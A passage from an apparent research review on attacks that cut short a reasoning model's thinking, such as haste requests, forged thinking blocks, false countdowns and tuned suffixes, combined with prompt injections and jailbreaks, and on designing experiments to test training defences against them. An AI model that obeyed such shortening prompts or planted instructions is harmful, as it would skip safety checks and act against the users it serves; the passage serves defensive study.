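RECAP and TARS were not among the nine defences. Their developers report better results on harmful and harmless prompts together, but they measured over-refusal on XSTest, where Peng and colleagues' models already scored at least 90 before training. Ri and colleagues used prompts that models find much harder to recognise as harmless, and RECAP and TARS might do worse on those.

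### Training for shorter, cheaper reasoning

Developers also train models to reason less, because tokens cost money. A simple reward for this is

$$r = \text{correct} - \lambda L,$$

where "correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $L$ is the reasoning length, and $\lambda$ is the price of a token. Whether this makes a model easier to hurry remains largely an open question. The most direct evidence would be a comparison of the same model before and after such training, with the same shortening prompts, and none of the work above includes one.

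A model that normally reasons in fewer tokens isn't necessarily more vulnerable. Suppose one model needs 800 tokens to check a request and an efficient version does the same work in 300. An attack that halves the reasoning leaves both with half the work done. An attack that stops both after 50 tokens leaves the efficient model with a sixth of the work done and the other with a sixteenth.

This training could still do harm in two ways. If the developer rewards short reasoning only on mathematics, checking for planted instructions uses tokens without increasing the reward, so the model may learn to stop checking. And if the training data pair requests for speed with short reasoning, the model will learn to obey such requests, perhaps including those on a web page. The planted triggers show that a model needs few examples to learn an association like this, though Zhu and colleagues were deliberately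 trying to create it.

### A decisive test

A convincing experiment would train three copies of the same reasoning model. The first would train on requests that include shortening prompts. The second, a control, would train for the same amount on the same requests, with neutral text in place of those prompts. Without the control, any improvement might come from the extra safety training alone. The third would train only to use fewer tokens when reasoning, which would show whether efficiency training makes a model more susceptible to shortening prompts.

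Researchers should keep entire kinds of shortening prompt out of training and use them only for testing. If they train on requests for haste and test on reworded requests for haste, they learn little about how the model would handle unforeseen attacks. They could instead train on requests for haste and typed commands, then test on forged thinking blocks, false countdowns and tuned suffixes.

Evaluations of this training should combine each shortening prompt with injections that break an explicit rule and with jailbreaks, since reasoning helps against these to different degrees. They also need harmless requests with the same shortening text, to measure over-refusal, and easy questions from users who are in a hurry, to check that the model hasn't learned to reason too long, such as by writing 2,000 tokens before naming the capital of France.

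For every response, they would record the reasoning in both the thinking block and the answer, whether the attack succeeded, and whether the model refused. Let $P_c$ and $P_t$ be the attack success rates for the control and the trained copy, $m$ the main attack and $s$ the shortening prompt. The benefit of the training is

$$D = [P_c(m+s) - P_c(m)] - [P_t(m+s) - P_t(m)].$$

For example, if the shortening prompt raises the success rate from 10% to 30% on the control but only from 10% to 20% on the trained copy, $D$ is 10 percentage points. The researchers would need about 430 independent attempts in each of the four conditions to have an 80% chance of detecting a benefit of that size at the usual 5% significance level.

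$D$ alone doesn't show what the training protected, so they would have to look at all three measurements together:

| Reasoning length under attack | Attack success | Over-refusal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds up | Falls | Unchanged | The training preserved useful reasoning |
| Holds up | Unchanged | Unchanged | The extra tokens are padding |
| Collapses | Falls | Unchanged | The training made direct answers safer |
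| Collapses | Falls | Rises | The model has learnt to refuse hurried requests |

In the first case, the researchers could confirm the explanation by cutting the trained copy's reasoning to the length of the control's. If attacks then succeed more often, the preserved reasoning was protecting the trained copy.

A fixed list of test prompts would still make the trained copy look more resistant than it is, because nobody wrote those prompts to attack that copy. The researchers should give attackers the same time and number of attempts to find new prompts that shorten each copy's reasoning, then compare how well the best prompt works against each.
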